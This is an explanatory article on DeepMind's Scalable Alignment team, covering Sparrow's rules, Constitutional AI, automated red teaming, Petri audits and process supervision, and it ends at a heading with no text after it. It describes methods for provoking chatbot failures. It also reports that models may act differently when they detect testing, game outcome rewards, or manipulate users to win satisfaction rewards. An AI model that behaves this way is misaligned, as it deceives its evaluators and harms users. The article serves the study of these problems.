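# DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team: Its Influence on AI Alignment and How Its Work Is Judged

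## What was the Scalable Alignment team, and what did it set out to do?

The Scalable Alignment team was a research group at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google owns. It worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and especially on cases where people can't easily tell whether a system has done what they wanted. Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier run a safety team at OpenAI, led the group until the end of 2023. Its members wrote or helped write several papers on large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots. The best known describe Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow written rules, and a way of using one language model to find another's failures.

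### Human feedback and where it runs out

The team started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its first round of training, a language model only continues text, and for most tasks nobody can write a formula that separates useful continuations from useless ones. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attributed part of the difficulty to users having only an implicit understanding of what they want. Their proposal, also from DeepMind, was to learn the formula from people.

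Chatbot training usually has raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the fitting adjusts the scores until the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is close to 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. The chatbot is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for the raters, who could never read that many answers.

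All of this depends on the raters being right. Suppose someone buying a house asks a chatbot to summarise a 90-page building survey, and a rater has five minutes to choose between two summaries. One is clear and well laid out but omits a line on page 61 about movement in a load-bearing wall. The other is clumsier but includes it. A rater who hasn't read the survey will probably choose the first. The reward model then learns to favour smooth summaries, and so does the chatbot, even when they leave out something important.

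Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep human supervision accurate when the work is too hard for people to check unaided. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), Irving gave the podcast host Daniel Filan the example of a model that reads 100 terabytes of data and bases its answer on all of it. The full explanation is far too long for anyone to read, so people need a procedure that finds the small part most likely to change their minds and shows it to them. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) set the target as supervision close to what a person would give if they fully understood all the reasons behind an output. They prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can suggest watching a large number of outputs, which is a different problem.

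### The team and its neighbour

Irving has written that he left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019. It isn't clear when his group there took the name Scalable Alignment. The earliest DeepMind paper that the group later listed as its own dates from 2021. In May 2022, Irving and Rohin Shah, a researcher on a sister team called Alignment, published a post advertising DeepMind jobs on Irving's team. The two teams together had roughly 20 to 25 full-time people around then.

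Shah and Irving said that, "very roughly", the Alignment team generated approaches and Scalable Alignment made them scale. Alignment ran many small projects and focused mainly on systems that knowingly act against their designers' wishes. It used conceptual arguments to judge whether a technique could scale, which is quick but yields less feedback from reality. Scalable Alignment ran fewer projects, on the strongest models DeepMind had. Its stated aim was to remove subtle biases, factual errors and deceptive behaviour even where people would normally miss them.

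Irving made the distinction slightly differently when he spoke to Filan. The first question was whether a model will explain itself honestly or ignore the exercise and deceive its overseers. The second was how to make the exercise powerful enough, and tolerant enough of human mistakes, to supervise a strong system. He mostly worked on the second and assumed that the first had some rough solution. This was a large assumption, and he was open about it, saying he thought that safety needed both.

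The team also had two aims from the start. DeepMind's job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment*, asked recruits to use communication between people and machines as a tool for safety and to reduce the harms that language models themselves cause. Irving worked on language because people say what they want in words, so aligning a system for any task will involve language as well as that task. If the task is also language, there is one less thing to build.

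Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind in December 2023 for the UK government's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) and started there in April 2024. The government announced his appointment on 5 February 2024, when the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth (2024), described Scalable Alignment in *AI Safety Institute* as DeepMind's safety team for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work).

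Irving gave his reasons for leaving in *Why I joined AISI*. He wrote that safety research was moving too slowly relative to AI, and that too few technical people worked close to policy. He also wrote that safety work inside the laboratories speeds up AI as well as making it safer. He thought this tradeoff was often worth making, but it made him uneasy day to day. He had acknowledged the same concern to Filan in 2022, since a method that gets powerful behaviour out of a weak human signal is useful to anyone who wants powerful behaviour.

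By February 2025, Google DeepMind was recruiting for a single AGI Safety & Alignment Team that had "evolved out of" the two earlier teams. Irving has moved on again. When Tom Reed interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2026, Irving was chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence.

### The plan of May 2022

The default way to build an assistant is to train a large model on internet text and then fine-tune it on tasks that people judge. Shah and Irving saw three ways this could go wrong. The judges may be unreliable because they miss subtle errors, reason badly or lack context, as with the house survey. The model's reasoning may be hidden, so people see what it did but not why. And a model that reasons well in one case may still fail in situations unlike those in its training.

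The team planned a remedy for each problem. Judges would get advice from peers and experts, and help from models that explain themselves, cite evidence and argue against their own answers when those are wrong. In the survey case, a model might point the rater to page 61. To address hidden reasoning, the team wanted explanations that match the process behind the answer, which might mean getting the model to reason in the open or using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. For unfamiliar situations, the team planned to use red teaming, a deliberate search for failures that don't turn up in normal use.

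The post's argument that these remedies only work together has aged better than the rest of it. If raters get explanations but nobody checks that they match the model's reasoning, the chatbot can settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. For example, it can omit the wall because reassuring summaries score well, then explain that the wall was a minor matter. Shah and Irving thought that a perfectly faithful record of the reasoning might run to terabytes even when compressed, so it would be of little use to people who had no help in reading it. A team with both faithful explanations and help in reading them would still miss rare failures, so it would also need red teaming. Red teamers in turn depend on the other two remedies, because someone has to be able to recognise a failure before anyone can search for more like it.

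Their example of help for judges was debate, a training scheme in which two AI systems argue for and against an answer and a weaker judge decides who wins. By 2022 Irving was not committed to the details of debate. He and Shah wrote that the idea should be read as "agents should critique themselves", and that many procedures would fit this. DeepMind named two considerations for choosing among them: a procedure should be able to incorporate new interpretability tools as they arrive, and the models' explanations should give outsiders a means of oversight.

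Irving told Filan in July 2022 that he was fairly sure future models would critique themselves, but less sure about everything around that. He also said the team had not yet built the full system, with long debates over many rounds. The papers the team had published by then were therefore components, and it was not yet known whether the whole system would work.

### The papers

The hiring post lists nine works as examples of what the team had done. Two of them, grouped under one heading, are analyses of risk. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Zachary Kenton and colleagues examined what happens when designers accidentally specify the wrong thing, whether through poor training data, a flawed training objective, or some other mistake. They argued that a system that only produces text can still do damage, for example by deceiving or manipulating its readers. *Ethical and social risks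 of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, is broader and covers 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxicity, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from people trusting humanlike chatbots too much, and wider effects on jobs and the environment. Kenton's paper is closer to the long-term worry about alignment, while Weidinger's is closer to harms that were already visible.

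Two more papers are mainly about building language models rather than safety. The team needed strong models to experiment on. Jack Rae and colleagues (2021) described Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and discussed safety. Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) built a model that looks up passages in a database of trillions of words and word fragments as it writes.

The three safety papers all date from 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Ethan Perez and colleagues automated the search for language models' failures. Jacob Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite, a version of Gopher that supports its answers with quotations.

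The third, by Adam Gleave and Irving, gets less attention, partly because its method didn't quite work. Human judgements are expensive, so the aim was to collect them only for questions where a reward model's predictions are uncertain. The standard way to measure that uncertainty is to train several copies of a model and see how much their predictions differ, but with large language models this takes a lot of memory. Irving told Filan that retraining only a fifth of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter successor to Gopher, takes 28 gigabytes per copy, and he wanted about ten copies. Gleave and Irving used approximations that needed less computation, at a smaller scale. Their reward models were well calibrated overall, meaning that the confidence of their predictions matched how often they were right. But the differences between copies were only weakly related to actual errors. The method was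 meant to separate questions where more data would help from questions where raters simply disagree, and it could not do this reliably. Irving called the paper a partial negative result.

The last two works are older than the rest. Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell argued that debate depends on how people reason and judge, which only experiments with people can settle. The 2019 paper helps explain why the team wanted cognitive scientists with no machine learning experience in its 2022 hiring round.

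The main later papers came out over the next year and a half. Sparrow appeared in September 2022. In November 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on each step of a model's reasoning with feedback on the final answer alone. A theoretical paper on a more efficient form of debate followed in November 2023, a month before Irving left.

The nine works cover the plan unevenly. One paper addresses red teaming, and several address help for judges if debate counts, but none is mainly about making explanations match a model's true reasoning. Uesato's comparison, which appeared later, comes closest.

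### Whose work was it?

DeepMind introduced the list of nine as work "involving extensive collaboration with other teams", which makes it hard to say what the team achieved. ML Anthology's listing of Irving's publications, *Irving, Geoffrey*, places him 22nd of 28 authors on Borgeaud's paper, so it is hard to credit that paper to his team. Irving wrote the two debate papers at OpenAI, so they belong to his record and not to DeepMind's.

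The claim is strongest for the papers on red teaming, uncertainty and Sparrow. All three follow directly from the plan, and Irving is the last author on each, a position that in machine learning usually goes to the senior researcher. But Perez, Gleave and Sparrow's many other authors did much of the work, and not all of them belonged to the team.

It is harder to say which team produced Uesato's paper. In May 2022 Shah and Irving listed a test of process-based feedback on an existing benchmark as an Alignment team project, but by March 2023 process-based feedback counted as a Scalable Alignment project. The later debate paper is also hard to attribute to one team, since Shah and colleagues include it in their account of the successor team's work. It is safer to credit both papers to "DeepMind's safety researchers" than to either team.

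## How far did Sparrow's rules lead to Constitutional AI?

In 2023 Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, published 58 principles for its chatbot Claude and credited eleven of them to Sparrow's rules, so DeepMind's work did influence a competitor's product. It is much less clear whether Sparrow influenced Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic used to train Claude on those principles. Both methods start from a written list but use it differently.

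### How Sparrow's training worked

Amelia Glaese and colleagues presented Sparrow in September 2022. They started from Chinchilla, the successor to Gopher, gave it a prompt describing a respectful and polite assistant, and let it search the web with Google. They wrote 23 short rules for it. Some were meant to prevent harm, such as rules against threats and hateful or insulting comments. Others covered ordinary quality, such as staying on topic and not repeating itself, or prohibited it from pretending to be human.

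Raters did two jobs. In the first, they chose the best of several replies to the same message and noted whether a reply was plausible and supported by the search result shown with it. In the second, a rater received one named rule, tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. For example, a rater testing the rule against claiming a human identity might ask Sparrow where it went on holiday as a child. Judging a named rule makes clear what the rater is objecting to, since a plain thumbs-down could be a response to an insult, an invented fact or a dull answer.

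The team trained a separate reward model on each kind of judgement. The preference reward model is a standard one. The rule reward model takes a conversation and the text of one rule, and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. Because the rule's text is part of the input, a single model can cover all 23 rules. The team then used reinforcement learning to train Sparrow on both scores at once, with questions and conversations from several sources, including an automated red-teaming model.

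The two models also helped to choose replies after training. Sparrow wrote several candidates, and the system picked the one with the highest value of

score = e^P / (e^P + e^M) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

P is the candidate's preference score, M is the average preference score of typical replies, n is the number of rules, and each q is the estimated probability that the candidate follows a particular rule. The first factor turns the preference score into a number between 0 and 1. The second is the geometric mean of the n probabilities.

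Suppose M is 0 and there are three rules. Answer A has a preference score of 1 and rule scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, so it is more appealing but has probably broken the third rule. Its first factor is about 0.73 and its second, the geometric mean of its rule scores, is about 0.55, which gives an overall score of 0.40. Answer B has a preference score of 0 and scores 0.9 on every rule, so it gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and ranks higher. A single low score reduces a geometric mean more than an ordinary average, which would have put A ahead by 0.49 to 0.45.

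That harshness decreases as the list grows. If A scored 0.2 on one rule out of 23 and 0.9 on the rest, its second factor would be about 0.84 and its total about 0.62, well ahead of B. Irving told VentureBeat, in *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, that the long-term goal was many more rules, probably arranged in a hierarchy. A list that long would presumably have needed a different formula, or one that included only the rules relevant to the conversation.

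### What the rules achieved

Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The rate for the baseline, Chinchilla with a prompt but without this training, was 20%, according to *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, a summary of the research from the education company DeepLearning.AI. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) puts the difference at "roughly 3x", a generous rounding of 2.5. This is a large improvement against people who were trying to cause failures, but 8% of such attempts succeeding is still a lot for a product with millions of users.

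Raters judged 78% of Sparrow's answers to factual questions to be both plausible and supported by the evidence it cited, compared with 61% for the baseline. The Sparrow team measured this rather than correctness because even experts find correctness hard to check. A plausible answer with a supporting quotation can still be wrong if the quoted web page is wrong.

Sparrow did worse than Chinchilla on one test, Winogender, which measures gender stereotypes about occupations. On a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 means that every reply reinforces a stereotype, Chinchilla scored 0.06 and Sparrow scored 0.10. Both scores are low, but Sparrow's was higher even though it had been trained on a rule against stereotypes. The rule reward model evaluates one conversation at a time, so it cannot detect a slight bias that only shows up across hundreds of them.

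The team also tested whether 23 specific rules worked better than a single general rule against doing harm. Raters agreed with one another more about specific rules, at 0.53 against 0.37 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Classifiers did better too. Their AUC was 0.85 with specific rules and 0.77 with the general one. (AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen violation than to a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing.)

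Specific rules can leave gaps. The team looked for these and found that 19 of 566 dialogues, about 3%, contained harms that no specific rule covered. This is reassuring about the harms that raters thought to look for in 2022, but it provides little evidence about harms that nobody had thought of or that raters could not recognise. Still, this comparison is probably the best evidence in the Sparrow paper for its central idea, because it tests the breakdown into rules separately from the rest of the training.

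### What Constitutional AI does differently

About eleven weeks later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic had trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harm. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but a language model judged them for harm, and people supplied only a list of principles and a few worked examples for it to use.

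The first of two training stages starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instructed the model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and then to rewrite the answer without it. The rewritten version calls the plan an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The researchers repeated this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time, and fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

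In the second stage, that model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the one that better fits a randomly drawn principle. A typical principle is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The label records the judging model's confidence, so a 70% preference for one answer counts as 0.7 rather than 1. The researchers fitted a reward model to these AI judgements of harm and 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness, then used it to train the first model with ordinary reinforcement learning.

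Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained with human harm labels. A change in the crowdworkers' instructions may explain part of this gap. Anthropic's earlier raters had tended to reward evasive answers, such as a flat refusal to discuss a topic, so the human-feedback models had learned to be evasive. For the new comparison, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained their objections.

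Self-criticism, the part of the method that looks most like the DeepMind team's own plan of May 2022, made little difference to the harmlessness scores of large models. Asking these models directly for a revision produced almost the same scores as asking for a critique first. The critiques were also often inaccurate or overstated.

The two systems also use rules differently. Sparrow's rule reward model gives a separate estimate for each rule, so an engineer can see that a reply probably contains medical advice but no insult. Constitutional AI trains a single reward model on labels made with randomly drawn principles, so its score doesn't show which principle an answer violated. But Anthropic's method is faster and cheaper to update, because the company could change its definition of harm by editing a principle and having a model relabel the data, without collecting new human ratings.

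In May 2023, Anthropic publicly explained why Constitutional AI uses a model instead of people to judge harm, in a post partly preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Claude's Constitution*. Human review takes a lot of time and exposes people to disturbing material. Anthropic also expected crowdworkers to struggle to understand answers as they grew more complex. Irving's team had set out to solve that problem, but Sparrow still relied on people to judge harm. Using a model instead helps only if the model judges well.

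### How much of this came from Sparrow?

Bai and colleagues knew about Sparrow. They wrote that its breakdown of harmlessness into areas "has some commonality" with their use of principles, and they thanked Maja Trebacz, a Sparrow co-author, for comments on the draft. In a footnote, they described their own principles as ad hoc and "not carefully designed", unlike Sparrow's.

None of this shows that Sparrow gave them the idea. Comments on a draft come after most of the work is finished. The footnote suggests that they hadn't adopted Sparrow's rules for the experiments, since otherwise the contrast would make little sense. They also used warmer language about three earlier works on self-critique and feedback in natural language, calling the methods "very similar" to their first stage. One of those works was by William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI.

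The timing also makes a large influence less likely. The Constitutional AI paper came out eleven weeks after the Sparrow paper, so the project was probably already under way when Sparrow appeared, although a well-staffed laboratory could perhaps have built the method, trained models of several sizes and collected more than 18,000 human comparisons in that time. The paper's contribution statement credits the main ideas to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who talked them through with three colleagues there: Askell, Kadavath and Bai.

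Chatbots had written rules before DeepMind published Sparrow in September 2022. In January of that year, Romal Thoppilan and colleagues at Google had published LaMDA, a dialogue model with a list of safety objectives. Crowdworkers marked replies that violated them, and a classifier trained on those labels filtered out unsafe candidates. Sparrow added targeted attacks on single rules and a model that could score each rule separately. But Anthropic could have taken the idea of writing down what a chatbot must not do from LaMDA, which Bai and colleagues also cite.

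The most important difference is that Sparrow lacks Constitutional AI's central step, which is to use a model's own interpretation of a principle as the training signal in place of human labels. Sparrow's rule reward model is an AI system, but it learned from people's judgments of actual conversations.

There may be an older link through Irving that predates the DeepMind team. *Constitutional AI* cites his 2018 debate paper as an early proposal for having AI help to supervise AI. Two of his co-authors on the OpenAI debate papers, Amodei and Askell, also co-wrote *Constitutional AI*.

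### The eleven principles in Claude's constitution

The case for influence is far stronger for Claude's own principles. Anthropic explained in a 2023 policy note that the research paper's list was not the one it used for Claude. When Anthropic published Claude's list in May 2023, it grouped the principles by source. Colwell's *What Are The Principles Upon Which The Constitution Of Anthropic's Claude Is Built?* reproduces the list with its headings. Eleven principles appear under Sparrow's rules, eight under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and four under Apple's terms of service. More than half of the list came from Anthropic's own research. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), a work of legal scholarship, also cites Anthropic as the source for the claim that Claude's principles drew on Sparrow.

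The explicit credit makes this good evidence. Similar wording alone would prove little, because anyone who writes rules for a chatbot will probably forbid threats. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans voted on possible rules and proposed their own. One of the 75 resulting principles is to choose the response that is "least threatening or aggressive", and the same sentence appears in the Sparrow group of Claude's list.

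Anthropic changed the form of the rules when it borrowed them. Sparrow's rule banned threatening statements outright. In Claude's version, a model picks the less threatening of two replies, because Constitutional AI learns from comparisons. Under other principles in the group, the model picks the reply that makes fewer unsupported assumptions about the user, or that gives less impression of having medical authority, having a body, or trying to build a relationship with the user.

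So Anthropic used Sparrow's rules but not its methods for enforcing them. DeepMind had expected nearly the reverse. The Sparrow team had called its rules preliminary and thought the enforcement methods would carry over to a better set.

The borrowed principles made up about a fifth of the list, and it is hard to say how much they changed Claude's behaviour. In the 2022 experiments, adding more principles had no significant effect on overall harmlessness scores, so Claude might have been about as harmless without the borrowed ones. They may have mattered more on narrow points, because a model told to be wise and ethical wouldn't obviously send people to a lawyer or avoid implying that it has a body.

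### Specific rules after Sparrow

Anthropic's later paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), tested models trained on a single general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models became harmless assistants and expressed no interest in power, although the principle didn't mention power. More detailed lists of principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

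This only appears to conflict with Sparrow's results, because the two studies addressed different questions. People did the judging for Sparrow, and a general rule worked badly partly because they disagreed about what counts as harm. A single large model applies a general principle using its own fairly stable interpretation, which removes much of the disagreement but doesn't make the interpretation correct. Having models do the judging therefore weakened the case for specific rules as an aid to human raters, but not as a means of precise control.

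OpenAI's rule-based rewards are closer to Sparrow's method. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) starts from the instructions that a company has to write for human annotators. To get consistent scores from 1 to 7, the company might tell them to give a short, apologetic refusal a 7 and take off a point for each fault, such as judgemental language. Instructions that detailed are already close to a checklist, so the OpenAI researchers broke the desired behaviour into small statements that are true or false of a reply. They had a language model grade these statements and fitted a function that turns the grades into a safety score, which they added to the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness.

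OpenAI's researchers acknowledged the clear parallel with Sparrow's two reward models. They described Sparrow as the most closely related work on human feedback, and said a main difference was that they used AI feedback instead of Sparrow's human-labelled conversations. This acknowledges Sparrow's method more clearly than anything in *Constitutional AI* does, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have done something else without Sparrow.

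OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, is linked to Sparrow through Amelia Glaese, Sparrow's first author. The reference list of *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) names her last among the method's 15 authors. The method teaches a model the text of OpenAI's safety policies, so that it can recall the relevant passages and reason about them before it answers. A judge model that can read the policies scores the results. In Sparrow, the rules shaped the reward, but the chatbot never had to consult them. Glaese worked on both projects, but this doesn't show which ideas she brought from Sparrow to the later method.

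In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2023 list of principles with a long document that explains to Claude why it should behave in certain ways. *Claude's constitution* (2026) acknowledges that clear rules are more transparent, but generally favours good judgement applied in context and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. An outside expert had raised a similar objection to Sparrow's rules in 2022, telling VentureBeat that a fixed rule could be right in most cases but miss rare, sensitive ones. According to Fortune (2026), Claude still critiques and revises its answers in training by reference to the constitution.

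Claude's constitution no longer lists the eleven Sparrow principles, but breaking a standard into separate rules is still useful for testing. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers divided the 30,000-word document into 205 rules and checked Claude models against them. The newer models, trained on the constitution, broke far fewer rules than older ones.

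## What came of the team's automated red teaming and process supervision?

Google and Anthropic now routinely use automated red teaming, in which one language model finds another's failures, to test their models. Process supervision, which gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, has had less success. In 2023 it looked like the better way to make language models reliable at mathematics, but from 2025 the leading published method for training reasoning models rewarded correct final answers and ignored the steps.

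### How the red-teaming loop worked

Most earlier searches for chatbot failures relied on people to write the test questions, which is slow and limits the search to what the testers think of. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the work in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. A "red" model wrote questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier estimated the probability that each answer was harmful. The researchers then collected the questions that led to answers rated harmful. Gopher was the red model, and a chatbot version of it was the target. The classifier was a much smaller model from the same family, trained on conversations between chatbots and people trying to provoke the chatbots.

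They tried four ways of generating questions:

- They asked the red model for a list of questions to ask someone, and sampled half a million.
- They added a few of those questions to the request as examples, favouring the ones that had drawn offensive answers.
- They fine-tuned the red model on the questions that had worked.
- They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for drawing offensive answers and a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

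The first half-million questions drew offensive answers 3.7% of the time, which gave 18,444 failures. Only 2.3% of these questions were offensive themselves. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of offensive answers above 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible", so a developer who fixed the fault they exposed would have learned little about others. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the model's starting point, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human testers. Developers can use both varied and repetitive questions, since varied ones test more topics and repetitive, effective ones resemble those of a determined attacker.

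The same loop found other kinds of failure. In 1,709 answers, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. When the red model asked for phone numbers 100,000 times, 3,206 answers contained one, and some gave a real hospital's number as the chatbot's own. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made further offensive replies more likely. Some findings suggested fixes. For example, the researchers traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in the training data.

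They also had the red model write names of social groups and question templates to go with them. A person still had to edit the list of groups, which included gnomes and people who like brunch. The researchers then compared how often the chatbot was offensive about each group. This comparison can reveal a bias that shows up only across many outputs, which Sparrow's rule classifier could not detect. The chatbot was offensive more often about majority groups, such as white men, and the researchers suspected that its prompt was the cause.

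The method's main limit is its classifier, which finds only failures that someone can already define. A text pattern can catch phone numbers, and a classifier trained on human labels can catch insults, but neither would detect that a fluent summary of a building survey left out the damaged wall. Perez and colleagues acknowledged that a flawed classifier could miss whole kinds of failure, and presented the method as a complement to manual testing. If the loop finds nothing, the chatbot may be safe, the red model may have generated the wrong questions, or the classifier may have missed the bad answers. For this reason, the team's plan of May 2022 did not rely on red teaming alone.

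### From test questions to automated audits

Within months, DeepMind used the simplest version of the method to write provocative questions for training its chatbot Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) compared versions of Sparrow trained with and without red-teaming data, and with and without a reward for following rules. Each addition reduced rule-breaking, and the two together reduced it most. However, the red-teaming data came from both people and a model, so the comparison can't show how much the automated part contributed.

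Anthropic had been collecting attacks written by people, and released 38,961 of them with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). In December 2022, Bai, Perez and colleagues cited Perez's earlier paper and said that their new, less evasive assistant should make it easier to "scale up automated red teaming". That same month, Perez and others at Anthropic widened the aim from catching single bad answers to measuring how a model tends to behave. They used language models to write sets of test questions for tendencies such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

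Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes "extensive use of automated red teaming" and cites Perez's paper as one of three sources. Google now searches for problems of tone, helpfulness and neutrality as well as policy violations. It turns what it finds into new training and test data, which shortens the time between finding a problem and fixing it.

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that tests models over whole conversations. A researcher describes a situation to explore, and an "auditor" model acts it out with the model being tested, playing the users and simulating any tools. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models, using 111 starting instructions, and has since used it to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Petri is also a major part of the UK AI Security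 Institute's tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that its results would be seen as neutral. Anthropic has also had Claude search for fixes to alignment failures, and used Petri as one check that the fixes worked beyond the tests Claude had seen.

Petri's auditor, target and judge correspond closely to the three parts of Perez's loop, but Petri may not have been based on it. Anthropic's announcement of the latest version doesn't mention the 2022 paper, and anyone automating this kind of test would need something to ask the questions and something to mark the answers. Perez's move to Anthropic makes a connection plausible but doesn't establish one.

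A judge model loosens the main limit of the original method because it can work from a written description of bad behaviour, so researchers don't have to train a new classifier for each kind. But they still have to think of the behaviour, and the judge has to detect it. A newer problem for auditors is that models often detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures against this in January, and the third version has an add-on that tests a model with the instructions and software it would have in real use.

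### Marking the working

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared giving a language model feedback on its final answer with giving it feedback on each step of its working. The researchers used grade-school word problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a correct answer came from working with at least one faulty step, which checking the answer alone can't catch. In one such case, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the right total.

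In the simplest comparison, the outcome-trained model learned from those of its own solutions that reached the right answer, while the process-trained model learned to imitate solutions written by people. In the later rows of the table, a reward model helps choose among 96 attempts at each problem.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome supervision | 23.5% | 19.8% |
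| Process supervision | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome supervision, outcome-trained reward model chooses | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process supervision, outcome-trained reward model chooses | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process supervision, step-trained reward model chooses | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Outcome supervision produced almost as many right answers with far less supervision, since it needed only a number for each problem instead of a written solution. But its right answers more often rested on bad reasoning. The size of that gap is uncertain. Raters checked 200 correct answers per model and often disagreed. If reasoning counted as bad only when both raters objected, the 19.8% in the first row would fall to 7.9%. If one objection were enough, it would rise to 31.7%. The corresponding range for process supervision is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap.

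The most surprising result was that the reward model trained on outcomes agreed more often with human labels of each step (85% of the time) than with outcome-based labels (77%). The outcome-based labels marked every step of a solution "correct" if the final answer was right and "incorrect" if it was wrong. For the human labels, which were used to train a reward model on process, people marked the first major mistake in a solution.

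Uesato and colleagues suspected that the reward model predicted whether an answer was right by checking whether the steps looked sound, because this was easier than solving the problem. In arithmetic this works well, because a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. The reward model therefore supplied something close to process feedback while needing only outcome feedback for its own training. When the researchers trained the outcome-supervised model against this reward model instead of against final answers, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

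They warned that this might not happen outside mathematics. If a chatbot is rewarded for satisfying users, manipulation may help it earn that reward, and training a reward model on satisfaction would not teach it to penalize manipulation. They also pointed out that the steps a model writes may not be the ones it used to reach its answer. Their experiment measured whether the written reasoning was correct, so it made only limited progress toward the team's goal of explanations that match the model's actual reasoning.

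### Ought's argument and OpenAI's larger test

Ought, a research group that built AI tools for reasoning, made the case for process supervision in April 2022, before DeepMind's experiment. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives two reasons to supervise process. For some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, the outcomes take too long to arrive. Where outcomes are available, a capable system will eventually learn to game whatever measure its developers use. Ought thanked Uesato for discussing the idea and commenting on a draft. Uesato's paper cites Ought and describes itself as the first empirical paper to discuss the distinction between process and outcome supervision in these terms.

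So Ought deserves most of the credit for the argument, and DeepMind's safety researchers deserve credit for first testing it thoroughly on problems in ordinary language. Although Irving is eighth of the paper's nine authors, there is little basis for saying his team invented process supervision.

Six months after DeepMind's paper, OpenAI reached a more favourable verdict on process supervision. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, a harder set of mathematics problems and about 800,000 human labels for individual steps, compared with DeepMind's 9,856. GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem and a reward model picked one. This method solved 78.2% of 500 test problems with the step-trained reward model, which beat the outcome-trained one however many solutions there were to choose from. On science and mathematics exams too recent to be in GPT-4's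 training data, the step-trained reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome-trained one 63.8%.

Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference from DeepMind's result to the amount of feedback. In their own data, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison DeepMind had made. With more step labels, process supervision did better. The difficulty of the problems probably mattered too. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a label that locates the error is much more informative than one that only marks the attempt wrong.

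This explanation is fairly convincing because OpenAI tested it separately. The two large reward models had been trained on different solutions, which made the main comparison unfair. The researchers then trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, varying only the type of label, and process supervision still performed better. They called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method was also the more effective one. They described their method as very similar to DeepMind's and thanked Uesato and his co-author Francis Song for feedback, so DeepMind's influence is well documented.

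But OpenAI's test used reward models only to choose among finished solutions, while DeepMind's also trained the solution-writing model against them. That kind of training gives a model many chances to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

### Reasoning models trained on outcomes

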